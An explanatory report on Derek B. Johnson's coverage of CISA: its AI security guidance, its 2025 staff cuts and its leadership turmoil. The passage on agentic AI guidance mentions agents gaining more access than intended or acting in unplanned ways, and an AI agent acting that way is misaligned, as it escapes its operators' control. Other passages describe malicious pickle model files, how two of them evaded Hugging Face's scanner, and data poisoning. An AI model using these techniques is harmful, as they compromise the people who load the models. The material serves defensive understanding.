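# Derek B. Johnson's reporting on CISA, its AI work and its 2025 upheaval

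## Johnson's beat and CISA's AI work up to January 2025

Derek B. Johnson is a reporter at CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, where his beat includes cybersecurity, elections and the federal government. He has covered cybersecurity since 2017, and has a journalism degree from Hofstra University and a master's in public policy from George Mason University. According to Roush's *CyberScoop News hires Johnson as a reporter*, he was a freelance technology journalist, then a senior staff writer at the trade magazine Federal Computer Week (FCW), then a senior reporter at SC Media before joining CyberScoop. He spent three years at FCW covering cybersecurity policy. At SC Media he covered the federal government's dealings with critical infrastructure and the private sector, which is close to what CISA does. At CyberScoop he shares coverage of CISA with colleagues, chiefly Tim Starks and Greg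 Otto, who write many of the site's stories about the agency.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian cyber defence agency. Congress created it within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2018, as then director Jen Easterly recalled at CSIS's public event *CISA Strategic Plan for 2023-2025*. It leads national work to find and reduce risks to the country's infrastructure, both the computer networks and the physical systems behind such services as power, water, telecommunications and elections.

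Private companies own much of that infrastructure, and CISA has little power to command them. It publishes warnings and guidance, offers services and shares information about threats, all of which companies are mostly free to ignore. Its binding powers apply mainly to civilian federal agencies, which it can direct to fix a known flaw by a given date. Nearly all of its AI work for outsiders up to January 2025 was advice, so the effect depended on whether AI companies and infrastructure operators followed it.

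### The AI roadmap of November 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things directed DHS to promote AI safety standards globally and to protect US networks and critical infrastructure. CISA released its AI roadmap on November 14 with a press release, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the roadmap, CISA (2023) combined tasks from the order with others it chose itself, sorted them into five "lines of effort", and proposed how to measure each one.

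| Line of effort | One of its tasks | Proposed yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI responsibly in CISA's own mission | Test AI tools that look for vulnerabilities in critical government software | More responsible uses of AI across the agency |
| Assure AI systems | Put an AI vulnerability through the existing process for disclosing software flaws, as a trial | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance on AI |
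| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Set up JCDC.AI, an AI effort inside the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's body for joint work with industry and other governments | Number of publications and engagements |
| Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | Write AI security guidance together with foreign partners | Share of AI documents produced with partners |
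| Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruit interns, fellows and staff who know AI | More AI expertise on the staff |

None of these measures counts attacks stopped or flaws fixed, and CISA could meet the one for critical infrastructure simply by publishing more. The agency seems to have known the measures were weak. It called them "notional", promised more specific ones in its annual operating plans, and admitted that measuring effectiveness is hard.

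CISA wrote that it meant "assure" in two senses. In AI research, assurance is a process for making sure that a system's results are valid, explainable, ethical and fair. In security, it means confidence that a system's safeguards enforce its security policy. The heading "assure AI systems" therefore covers much more than the tasks under it, which are nearly all about security: risk assessments, testing, vulnerability handling, and inventories of software components. Bias comes up elsewhere in the roadmap, in the tasks on CISA's own use of AI.

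At least some of the tasks produced results. Executive Order 14110 had required a pilot of AI for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government systems. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* records that the agency supplied a report on the pilot, which DHS was to deliver to the White House on July 26, 2024. CISA also promised an inventory of its own uses of AI, which had a dozen entries by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer*. The uses were mostly routine: sorting threat intelligence feeds, helping to process incident reports, and spotting personal information in data the agency was about to share.

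Johnson also reported on malicious use of AI in 2024, but he focused on elections. CyberScoop published his "Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections" that spring. Its sister site StateScoop ran his stories on an AI-made robocall in New Hampshire and on officials who used AI to train election workers for chaos at the polls.

The Trump administration rescinded the order behind the roadmap, Executive Order 14110, according to an April 2025 editor's note above Bowen's (2023) article, *Biden’s “Sweeping” AI Executive Order is Here. Is the Cybersecurity Industry Ready?* The copy of the roadmap on CISA's site is now marked "ARCHIVE" on every page, with no date or reason given.

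### "AI is a type of software system"

The roadmap rests on secure by design, the principle that makers should build security into a product from the start instead of leaving it to customers. Three months earlier, in August 2023, Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser at the agency, had applied the principle to AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*.

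They began by arguing that AI "is software that does fancy data processing", so the software industry's existing practices for design, testing, incident response and retiring old products should apply to it too. They named two practices that AI developers were neglecting. Flaws in AI systems should get entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number, and models and the data they depend on should appear in a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. They thought shortcuts created more work later in AI than in other software, and called AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, the work that developers put off. OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023), a news brief, opened with the same warning that machine learning code is particularly difficult and expensive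 to fix after deployment.

Lai and Spring acknowledged that AI has weaknesses ordinary software lacks. An attacker can craft an input that a model misclassifies, causing a car to misbehave on a road course or a security camera to miss an object. But they argued that an attacker could also change the model's output by breaking into the underlying computer, using methods attackers already know well. They concluded that problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

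This is a sensible guide to what to fix first, but it is weaker as a general claim because it assumes that the attacker can reach the underlying computer. For someone who can only show an object to a camera, the crafted input is the only attack available. Lai and Spring accepted that some issues would remain after developers had done all the standard work. They also drew one rule specific to AI, that a cautious organisation would guard access to a model as closely as access to its training data, since attackers can sometimes extract that data from the model.

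CISA officially extended its general secure-by-design principles to AI in October 2023, when it updated them with 13 other governments. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) highlighted the update's note that the principles also apply to makers of AI systems and models. In workshop slides, Spring (2024) counted 17 partner organisations behind that step.

### Who must act when a model file can run code

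Lai and Spring wrote only one sentence about model files, saying that systems that process them "should protect against untrusted code execution attempts". Working through that recommendation shows what secure by design would change.

Suppose a firm that makes hospital software goes to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share trained models, and downloads one for reading X-rays. To share the model, its developer first had to serialise it, which means converting it from objects in a computer's memory into a file. Developers who use the programming language Python often do this with a "pickle" file, which contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. Loading the file carries out those instructions, which can include running any code the file's author put there. So the firm may give a stranger control of its machine just by opening the model.

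Without secure by design, the problem belongs to the hospital firm. It has to know that pickle files are dangerous, scan them, and, in the words of Splunk's *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, "implicitly trust the contents of the model file". Applying Lai and Spring's general principles to the case moves the work to other people and to earlier dates:

1. Whoever writes the software that loads models acts before releasing it. The loader should refuse to run code from a file, or accept only formats that cannot carry any. The customer should get this protection without changing settings or paying extra.
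2. The developer who publishes the model acts when saving it, by choosing a safer format. Hugging Face encourages one called safetensors.
3. If a flaw turns up after release, the maker of the loader gives it a CVE number and issues a fix. A bill of materials then tells the hospital firm whether its product contains the faulty part.
4. The hospital firm acts last, and all it has to do is install the fix.

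In practice, the older arrangement was common. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) studied how widely developers on Hugging Face used unsafe methods of serialising models. The software company Splunk found that more than 80% of the models it evaluated consisted of pickled code, and estimated that fewer than 1% of pickle files contained anything that would explicitly flag them as risky.

Johnson reported a real case of this weakness in early 2025, in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, though the article does not mention CISA. Researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs had found two models on Hugging Face with hidden code that opened a web shell, a tool for controlling a machine remotely. Hugging Face's scanner for such files, Picklescan, missed both.

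Johnson focused mainly on why Picklescan missed the two models, and he quoted only Karlo Zanki, a reverse engineer at ReversingLabs. Picklescan worked from a blacklist of dangerous functions, which Zanki called "not scalable or adaptable". The models had probably slipped past because their files used an unexpected kind of compression. A deeper fault was that Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, whereas Python runs each instruction as it reads it. An attacker can therefore put malicious code early in the file and break the file later. Python runs the code before it reaches the broken part, but the scanner has trouble with the broken file.

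Two files are weak evidence of a wave of attacks, and Johnson included Zanki's judgement that they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack. Splunk's low figure isn't very reassuring either, because a count of flagged files leaves out malicious files that went unflagged. ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, Hugging Face quickly removed them, and Picklescan got better at reading broken files. But these fixes came only after the models were published and an outsider reported them, and loading a pickle file could still run a stranger's code.

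### The guidelines with the United Kingdom

The joint guidance promised in the roadmap followed within two weeks. On November 26, 2023, CISA (2023) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Another 21 agencies and ministries, including some from every G7 member, helped to write them. According to the NCSC, agencies in the UK and 17 other countries, including the United States, endorsed the guidelines. CISA called them the first of their kind to be agreed globally, which somewhat overstates the reach of an agreement among 18 countries.

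The advice covers four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. It includes working out in advance how someone might attack the system, checking the supply chain, protecting the infrastructure around the model, and updating the model safely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023). The executive summary, reproduced in Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), is addressed to providers of any system that uses AI, including one built on other people's tools. By that definition, the hospital software firm in the example is also a provider and owes its customers the same care it would like from Hugging Face.

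SiliconANGLE described the guidelines as "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-standing security advice. That is fair, but Lai and Spring's point was that developers were skipping that advice. A bigger weakness is that the guidelines were only recommendations. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, called them "an historic agreement that developers must invest in", but a developer who ignored them faced no penalty.

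CISA still usually gave its AI advice as joint guidance, both in 2024 and after the cuts of 2025. Its list of AI publications includes *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, led by the National Security Agency's (NSA) AI Security Center, and an introduction to AI threats written by its Australian counterpart. The list also includes a piece on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. In that piece, CISA fitted AI testing into existing methods for evaluating software, repeating the argument of August 2023.

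### A chief AI officer and a playbook

CISA named Lisa Einstein its first chief AI officer on August 1, 2024, and gave the news exclusively to Axios (*CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*, 2024). She had joined in 2022 as executive director of the agency's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee and had led its AI work as senior adviser since 2023. CISA said the new post was meant to "institutionalize" its existing work of governing its own use of AI and getting infrastructure operators to develop and adopt AI safely. The chief AI officer depended on other staff to do this work, and some of CISA's AI staff left in 2025.

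FedScoop credited her time at the agency with the roadmap, the vulnerability pilot and a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary attack. The exercise brought together 50 AI experts from 15 companies, along with cyber defence agencies from several countries. The roadmap had called for such exercises.

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published the last AI document of the Biden years, a cybersecurity collaboration playbook, on January 14, 2025, six days before Donald Trump returned to office. CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing* described it as "one last push" for cooperation between government and industry. The FBI and the NSA's AI Security Center worked on it with many companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) lists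 the intended readers as organisations that provide, develop or adopt AI.

The playbook is mostly procedure. It includes instructions for companies on reporting a vulnerability in an AI product or an attack on one, and a checklist of what to include. CISA then combines the report with others, checks it, adds information from other sources and decides whether anyone needs to take defensive action. The hospital firm would use this process to warn others about a booby-trapped model.

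CISA left fairness and ethics out of the playbook, along with AI's risks to life, health, property and the environment. Every step is voluntary, and CISA (2025) says the procedures can help protect organisations "if adopted". The playbook set no penalty for a company that kept a break-in quiet.

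## The cuts at CISA in 2025

Less than three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, CISA began placing employees who had worked on elections on paid administrative leave. Politico first reported this on February 7. CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say* (2025) followed the next week with more detail. The article credits Tim Starks as a contributor. Johnson may well have been the main author, since he covers elections, but this is unconfirmed.

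### Election staff on leave

The article relies on three anonymous sources. One said the moves targeted people who worked on false and misleading information, and counted eight of them: four on the team or assigned to it, two who had left it in the past four years but still worked at DHS, and two who did similar election work at DHS. A second source confirmed that some, but not all, of CISA's election security team were on leave. The third said that a CISA employee due at a cybersecurity and AI event in Florida had cancelled at the last minute that Friday, after getting notice of the leave the same day. CyberScoop doesn't say what this employee worked on, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the agency was targeting its AI staff.

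More than eight election staff were on leave. NPR (2025) reported that a team of ten regional election security advisers was also on leave, and Dark Reading's *CISA Places Election Security Staffers on Leave* (2025) put the total at 17. In March the Democratic lawmakers Padilla and Morelle (2025) wrote to CISA that their committees had heard of more people on leave than first reported. DHS didn't answer CyberScoop's questions, but it confirmed the leave in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave* (2025) and said the leave would last while CISA reviewed its past election work.

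Kim Wyman, a Republican who had been Washington's secretary of state and then CISA's election security lead under Biden, told CyberScoop that small and medium-sized counties would suffer most. She said large counties could find other help against online propaganda, but the smaller ones "were already struggling".

CyberScoop also reported that Brandon Wales, a former executive director of CISA, had told a House hearing in January that the agency spent "something less than $2 million" on the disputed disinformation work the last time it checked. That is less than 0.1% of CISA's budget of about $3 billion. The small share is good evidence against the complaint that this work had distracted CISA from its other work, but not against the complaint that it was censorship, which would be just as serious at any level of spending.

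The cuts soon went beyond disinformation. Acting director Bridget Bean had ordered a review of every position and programme related to election security, going back to Trump's first term, according to CBS News. In a letter to Morelle on March 4, CISA (2025) said it had paused all its election security activities until the review was over. It cited Executive Order 14149, Trump's order on "ending federal censorship", as the basis for an initial review of its disinformation work. It also ended federal funding for several activities of the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), through which election offices shared warnings about threats. State and local officials would still get the help CISA gives to other critical infrastructure, such as security assessments and practice exercises.

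The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, ran the EI-ISAC and a similar centre for state governments, the MS-ISAC. CISA cut $10 million a year from the two centres' funding, according to The Record's *CISA cuts $10 million annually from ISAC funding for states*. CISA called that "less than half" of what it paid the nonprofit, StateScoop reported, and said some of the MS-ISAC's work would continue. DHS had earlier said that support for the MS-ISAC would not be disrupted. Together, the centres had given states threat briefings, help after attacks, and hundreds of sensors that detect unusual network activity. New Mexico's secretary of state, Maggie Toulouse Oliver, called the loss of the EI-ISAC "a big hit".

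CISA had promised continued help, but it was largely absent from the November elections in several states, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, a Democrat, said officials didn't know whether they could rely on the agency in 2026.

### What the Supreme Court decided

CyberScoop's February story contains a legal mistake that matters to the argument over the cuts. It says the Supreme Court cleared the agency in 2024, finding that its contacts with social media platforms were not "government suppression of free speech". In that case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove lawful posts. SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* records that the court ruled against them 6-3 because they lacked standing, the right to bring the suit.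 The court therefore did not decide whether the officials had suppressed free speech.

To get an order against the government, the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of something an official did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found that they had not, because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgement. That reasoning helps the government on the facts by weakening the link between what officials said and what platforms removed. But the court did not rule on whether the contacts broke the First Amendment. The three dissenting justices would have decided that question, and Justice Samuel Alito called the government's conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

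CyberScoop's *Supreme Court rejects effort to limit government communication on misinformation* (2024) correctly explained the ruling on standing and quoted a lawyer at the advocacy group Free Press, who said it left the main legal question open. The shorter version in 2025 wrongly presented the ruling as settling that question in CISA's favor.

In March 2026 the Justice Department settled with Missouri and Louisiana. The agreement permanently bars CISA and two health authorities from coercing platforms to remove content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) pointed to a lower court's finding that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some of the plaintiffs. But the settlement left open whether CISA had coerced anyone, and by then the administration defending the case agreed with much of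 the plaintiffs' complaint.

### Plans and actual departures

CISA made its first large cut in February, when it dismissed more than 130 probationary employees, who are mostly new to their jobs and easier to fire. On March 13 a federal judge in Maryland ordered the government to take them back, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. CISA then posted a message on its homepage asking them to get in touch so that it could rehire them and immediately put them on leave. It told them to email a Social Security number or date of birth in a password-protected attachment.

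Johnson covered the wider wave of such firings. His CyberScoop author archive lists a story in which Rob Joyce, a former top cyber official at the NSA, warned that firing probationary staff across the government would be "devastating" for cybersecurity and national security.

In April, Temple-Raston and Smalley (2025) reported a much bigger plan in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA*. They wrote that the agency wanted to remove about 1,300 people by cutting about half its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors. These numbers don't fit together well, since half the full-time staff would have been more than 1,300 people. The sources said officials were still deciding who would go and might change the plan. Likely targets included the National Risk Management Center, which studies risks to infrastructure, and the division that works with companies and states. The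 agency would keep a smaller version of the team that hunts for intruders in networks.

CISA doesn't seem to have carried out that plan as described. About 1,000 people had left by early June, mainly by accepting offers to leave. Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025) counted roughly 174 who had taken a first offer by March 28, and about 600 who took a second and whose last day was May 30. A former official told Axios that the agency was considering dropping its plans for mass layoffs because so many people had accepted.

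The remaining 200 or so are harder to account for. Axios' source thought they were probably contractors and members of teams that CISA had cut. But Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, reported that the total of 1,000 excluded contractors, and that many contractors had also stopped work after CISA abruptly cancelled their contracts. Two of Geller's sources also put the second round closer to 700.

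The White House's 2026 budget proposal, released the day the second group left, would have cut CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649. The proposed cut of 1,083 positions is close to the number of people who had already left, but it was a request to Congress rather than a count of departures. The two figures also start from different totals. A CISA employee told Geller that the agency was "down to around 2,200", which implies about 3,200 people before the cuts. The budget's starting figure of 3,732 probably included vacant posts. Losing 1,000 of 3,200 people is a cut of just under a third, the share that most outlets reported.

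The next cuts came during the government shutdown that began on October 1. DHS laid off 176 employees, and many or all of them worked at CISA, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency*. Axios calculated that 176 people would be 7% of the agency's staff at the end of May. That implies about 2,500 employees, 300 more than Geller's source had estimated, so nobody outside the agency seems to have had an exact count.

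Cybersecurity Dive reported that the October layoffs hit CISA's division that works with states, companies and foreign partners, the division that runs its round-the-clock watch centre, and a unit that helped protect chemical plants. The Cybersecurity Division had no layoffs.

DHS was also moving people out of CISA by ordering them to take jobs at immigration agencies, the disaster agency FEMA, or the service that guards federal buildings, often in another part of the country. Staff had seven days to reply, and DHS could fire anyone who refused. One employee quit after being ordered to report to Alaska. Another had worked on the response to ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The election staff who had been on leave since February were the first to get these orders, and as far as one former official knew, everyone in the core disinformation group had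 received one.

An official told Cybersecurity Dive that the reassignments seemed intended to make people quit. DHS said it "routinely aligns personnel to meet mission priorities" and would pay for moves of more than 50 miles. None of the reports gives a total for the reassignments, so the October layoffs and the 1,000 earlier departures together undercount the people CISA lost.

### A year of acting directors

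Jen Easterly, Biden's director, left in January, as political appointees usually do when the presidency changes hands. The Senate did not confirm a successor in 2025. Bean ran the agency first, as acting director. Madhu Gottumukkala, previously chief information officer at South Dakota's technology bureau, was deputy director by early June and later became acting director. Nearly all of CISA's other senior officials had also left by early June, according to an internal memo that Axios described.

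Trump's nominee for the permanent job, Sean Plankey, was still waiting for a vote in October. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had blocked the nomination in April to make CISA release a document on security flaws in the US telecommunications system. Some employees thought only a confirmed director could protect them from the White House and DHS. One official expected Plankey to do "fantastic things" but doubted anyone could undo the cuts.

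Acting director Gottumukkala reportedly failed a polygraph test and tried to force out the agency's chief information officer, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). CISA put career staff on leave in August while DHS investigated whether they had wrongly told him he needed the test to see certain secret material. They were still on leave in February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), in which Gottumukkala's critics in Congress said he had falsely accused the staff.

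### The AI and secure-by-design staff

Lisa Einstein, the chief AI officer CISA had appointed six months earlier, resigned in February. CISA classed her as probationary, but she was not fired; she left of her own accord and turned down the offer of deferred resignation, a person familiar with the matter said in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). She had never been on administrative leave.

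CISA was hiring around five more people for Einstein's team when the layoffs and the federal hiring freeze stopped the process. Recruiting AI experts was one of the five lines of effort in the agency's AI roadmap. When Nextgov/FCW asked about the state of the AI office, a spokesperson said only that "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" were working on AI. How many of Einstein's existing colleagues left is unknown. Trump had already rescinded the order that required agencies to have a chief AI officer.

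In April, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two of the main architects of CISA's secure-by-design initiative, announced on LinkedIn that they were leaving. Johnson's CyberScoop article *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* reports that neither gave a reason. Lord had run security at Yahoo and at the Democratic National Committee before joining CISA in 2022, and Zabierek joined a year later from a Harvard cybersecurity project. About 300 companies had signed the initiative's voluntary pledge by the time the two announced their departures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025).

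Johnson wrote that the departures "raise questions" about the initiative's future, which is fair because CISA hadn't cancelled it. Bean told him that the agency would keep urging companies to build secure products, though its "approaches" would evolve. Lord argued that the movement had outgrown CISA and would last without it. That may be true of the idea, but the pledge was voluntary, so it depended on CISA staff to recruit companies and keep asking them what they had done, and two of the most prominent had left.

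Travel restrictions, as well as departures, damaged the agency's work with outside organizations. The restrictions kept the remaining staff away from meetings with companies and states, and one official told Cybersecurity Dive that colleagues were taking personal leave to attend conferences.

### Waltz and the Signal guidance

In July, Mike Waltz, Trump's former national security adviser, told a Senate hearing that CISA's 2024 guidance had recommended Signal, an encrypted messaging app. His claim drew CISA into a scandal about military secrets. Waltz had discussed air strikes in Yemen with other officials on Signal and had added a journalist to the chat by mistake. Johnson covers the hearing in CyberScoop's *Waltz brushes off SignalGate questions, points finger at CISA* (2025).

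The passage Waltz read out did advise people at high risk of hacking to use an encrypted messaging app "such as Signal or other apps". But CISA had written the guidance for the public, after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into US telecommunications networks. Johnson pointed out that the agency has no authority over military operations and that it wasn't clear why Waltz thought voluntary advice would cover them. According to other reporting Johnson cited, Waltz had actually used TeleMessage, an insecure copy of Signal.

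The White House told Johnson that Signal was approved for government use. That approval lets officials have the app on their phones, but it doesn't establish that they should use it to plan air strikes. CISA didn't reply to his request for comment.

### Had CISA strayed from its mission?

DHS gave its bluntest reason for the cuts in October, when assistant secretary Tricia McLaughlin said that CISA under Biden "was focused on censorship, branding and electioneering". The layoffs were "part of getting CISA back on mission", she said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). Kristi Noem had made the same case at her confirmation hearing as Secretary of Homeland Security, calling for a "smaller, more nimble" agency. Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, proposed returning CISA to a "narrow mission" set by law, according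 to Democracy Docket's *CISA Puts Election Staff on Administrative Leave*.

This argument has some merit. CISA had grown quickly, adding more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025 by Axios' count. If that figure is net of departures, the agency was still larger after losing 1,000 people than it had been in July 2021. In October, DHS also spared the Cybersecurity Division, the part of CISA closest to the mission the department had described.

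But the censorship charge can explain only a small part of the cuts. The disinformation work cost under $2 million, and the first reports of employees on leave involved fewer than 20 people. CISA had already scaled back its contacts with social media companies on disinformation in 2022, under Easterly. The cuts also affected work on chemical plants and ransomware, which had no apparent connection to electioneering. Buyouts accounted for most of the losses, and they were a poor way to narrow the agency's mission because employees chose whether to leave. Matt Hartman, the second-ranking official in the Cybersecurity Division, was among those who left that spring.

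Most of the critics had worked at CISA or for Biden. Easterly warned in April that Trump's moves against cyber officials risked "hollowing out" and politicising the country's cyber defences (Satter, *Trump sackings are ‘dangerously degrading’ US cyber defences*). Those moves included an order to investigate Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, whom Trump had fired in 2020 after Krebs rejected claims of massive election fraud. Jack Cable, who had left the agency in January, told lawmakers that it had lost "its very best". Caitlin Durkovich, a former Biden adviser, argued that the upheaval was badly timed because attackers were starting to use AI for larger and more sophisticated attacks. The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute, later told members of Congress that the cuts to CISA's election work were a serious and continuing threat.

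These people knew the agency well, but they were mostly predicting harm. They named lost staff and services, but didn't point to an attack that succeeded because of the cuts. Such an attack would be hard to identify, because nobody can know whether a full staff would have stopped it. There is better evidence that the cuts harmed the agency itself. Bean said in June that CISA had "the right team in place", but by October an official there described a quiet office where people talked in whispers and didn't know whether to answer emails from the companies and states they were supposed to help.

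## AI security guidance from a smaller agency, May 2025 to October 2026

CISA kept publishing AI guidance as it shrank. Between May 2025 and October 2026, it jointly issued at least four voluntary guidance documents on AI security. The first came out in the same month that about 600 employees left under the second buyout offer.

| Date | Subject | Who signed | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Data used to train and run AI | NSA, CISA, FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators |
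| December 2025 | AI in operational technology | CISA, NSA, FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| May 2026 | AI agents | CISA, NSA, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Developers, vendors and operators of AI agents |
| October 2026 | Training and testing of highly capable AI agents | A Commerce Department centre, NSA and CISA | Companies that train or test such agents |

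### One dataset, from purchase to deletion

*AI Data Security* (2025), by NSA, CISA and partners, is based on the fact that a machine learning model gets its rules from data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the model's decisions.

The agencies describe three risks. The first comes from the data supply chain. Many organisations train models on data that others collected, and errors in that data can carry over to the model and to later models built on it. The second is poisoning, in which someone deliberately alters the data. The third is data drift, in which the data a model processes in use gradually stops resembling its training data, so its accuracy falls without any attack.

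Take the hospital software firm from the earlier example. Suppose it now wants to train its own model for reading X-rays, and buys 50,000 images from a data broker. If it followed the guidance, it would handle them roughly like this:

1. Before buying, the firm asks where the images came from and gets the broker to certify that they include no data known to be compromised.
2. When the images arrive, staff look for false or malicious material, keep out anything suspicious and sign the dataset digitally. They also compute a hash, a short code derived from the files. Changing a single pixel gives a different code, so staff can check later whether anyone has touched the images.
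3. The firm encrypts the images, limits who can open them, and replaces patients' details with realistic fakes.
4. An engineer who crops or flips an image for training saves the result as a new entry, notes the change and signs it. The log accepts only additions, so nobody can quietly rewrite its history.
5. The firm trains the model on secured computers and tests it. It tests again whenever it adds new data or feedback from users, and it protects that new data as carefully as the original images.
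6. Once hospitals are using the model, the firm keeps checking for risks, including drift. A hospital that buys a new scanner may produce images unlike any of the 50,000.
7. Before the firm reuses or throws out a drive, it securely erases the images.

This protects well against someone who tampers with the images after they arrive. It protects much less against a broker who sells bad images, because a signature on a poisoned dataset shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The firm then depends on its own inspection in step 2, and the agencies ask only that it verify the data "as much as possible". The broker's certificate doesn't help much either, since it covers only data already known to be compromised. The record of origins is more useful after bad images are discovered, when staff can use it to find others from the same source.

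The firm might instead start from a model that another company had trained. In that case, the agencies want the model's developer to vouch for the training data, and they advise caution with any model that comes without that assurance. This risk is separate from the one posed by pickle files, because a model file can be safe to open and still contain a model trained on poisoned data.

In its alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, CISA "encouraged" readers to adopt the guidance. The alert contains no order, even for the civilian federal agencies that CISA has some power to direct.

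### AI at the waterworks

CISA and partners' *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles for operators who want to use AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. An AI error in these systems can move a valve or a pump. Some plants already run predictive models fairly close to the machinery to look for early signs of a fault. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices.

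Suppose a town's waterworks adds chlorine to river water. Too little lets germs through, and too much is harmful. A vendor offers a model that predicts the right dose from the sensor readings.

The agencies' first principle is to understand AI, so the staff would learn how the model can fail before buying it. Because the model learned from past readings, a flood or a new source of water could make its predictions less accurate. It could also raise false alarms that distract the operators. If nobody can explain why it recommended a dose, a mistake will take longer to find and correct.

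Next, the waterworks should consider whether it has a good use for AI. In its press release on the guidance, the NSA (2025) advised operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. If the present method works and the model would save only a little chlorine, the waterworks should probably keep the present method. It should also find out whether the model works with its old equipment and who will hold the data. Collecting all the sensor readings in one place creates another risk, because an attacker could use them to plan more precise damage.

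If the waterworks goes ahead, it needs governance and assurance, which means deciding who answers for the model, testing it thoroughly, and bringing it under the plant's existing security checks. Regulators may want a record of how the plant reached its decisions, which is hard to produce if nobody can explain the model.

The remaining principle is to build in oversight and safeguards for when the model fails. The NSA's measures include sending data out to a separate AI system where appropriate, keeping a person involved in critical decisions, and adding fail-safes. At the waterworks, the model could run on a separate computer that receives copies of the readings and displays a recommended dose. An operator would decide whether to enter it, and the pump would not deliver any dose outside fixed limits.

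With that arrangement, an attacker who took over the model could give bad advice but couldn't use the model to operate the pump. The operator is a weaker protection. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skill of running equipment by hand. After two years of good recommendations, an operator may approve a bad one without much thought, but the limit on the pump would still work.

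All this is sensible, but it's a lot to ask of a small utility, which may have nobody on staff who can test a machine learning model.

### Agents that act by themselves

Unlike the waterworks model, which only makes recommendations, an AI agent carries out actions itself, such as sending a message or changing a file. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* and warned that agents might gain more access than intended, behave in unplanned ways, or leave it unclear who was accountable.

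CISA mainly recommended limiting what agents can do, above all by denying them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommended layered defences, strong identity management (so that an organisation knows which agent is acting and what it may do), and continuous monitoring. As in 2023, the agency wanted organisations to handle the new risks within their existing security frameworks.

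Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, encouraged developers, vendors and operators of agents to review the guide, according to CDO Magazine. The guide also advises starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. For example, a company might let an agent sort public enquiries for a few months before giving it access to the payroll.

TinyFish, an AI company, quotes the guide's advice that until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve fits this advice. Letting the agent send the money itself would be faster, but the company might not be able to recover a mistaken payment.

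TinyFish concluded that the agencies were telling companies to design for recovery instead of correctness. This slightly overstates the guidance, because CISA also recommended identifying possible attacks in advance and assessing security regularly. But the agencies did acknowledge that nobody yet had mature methods for evaluating agents. That acknowledgment is somewhat at odds with Andersen's statement, which presented the guide as part of CISA's support for American adoption of AI.

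### Johnson on the guidance for frontier AI companies

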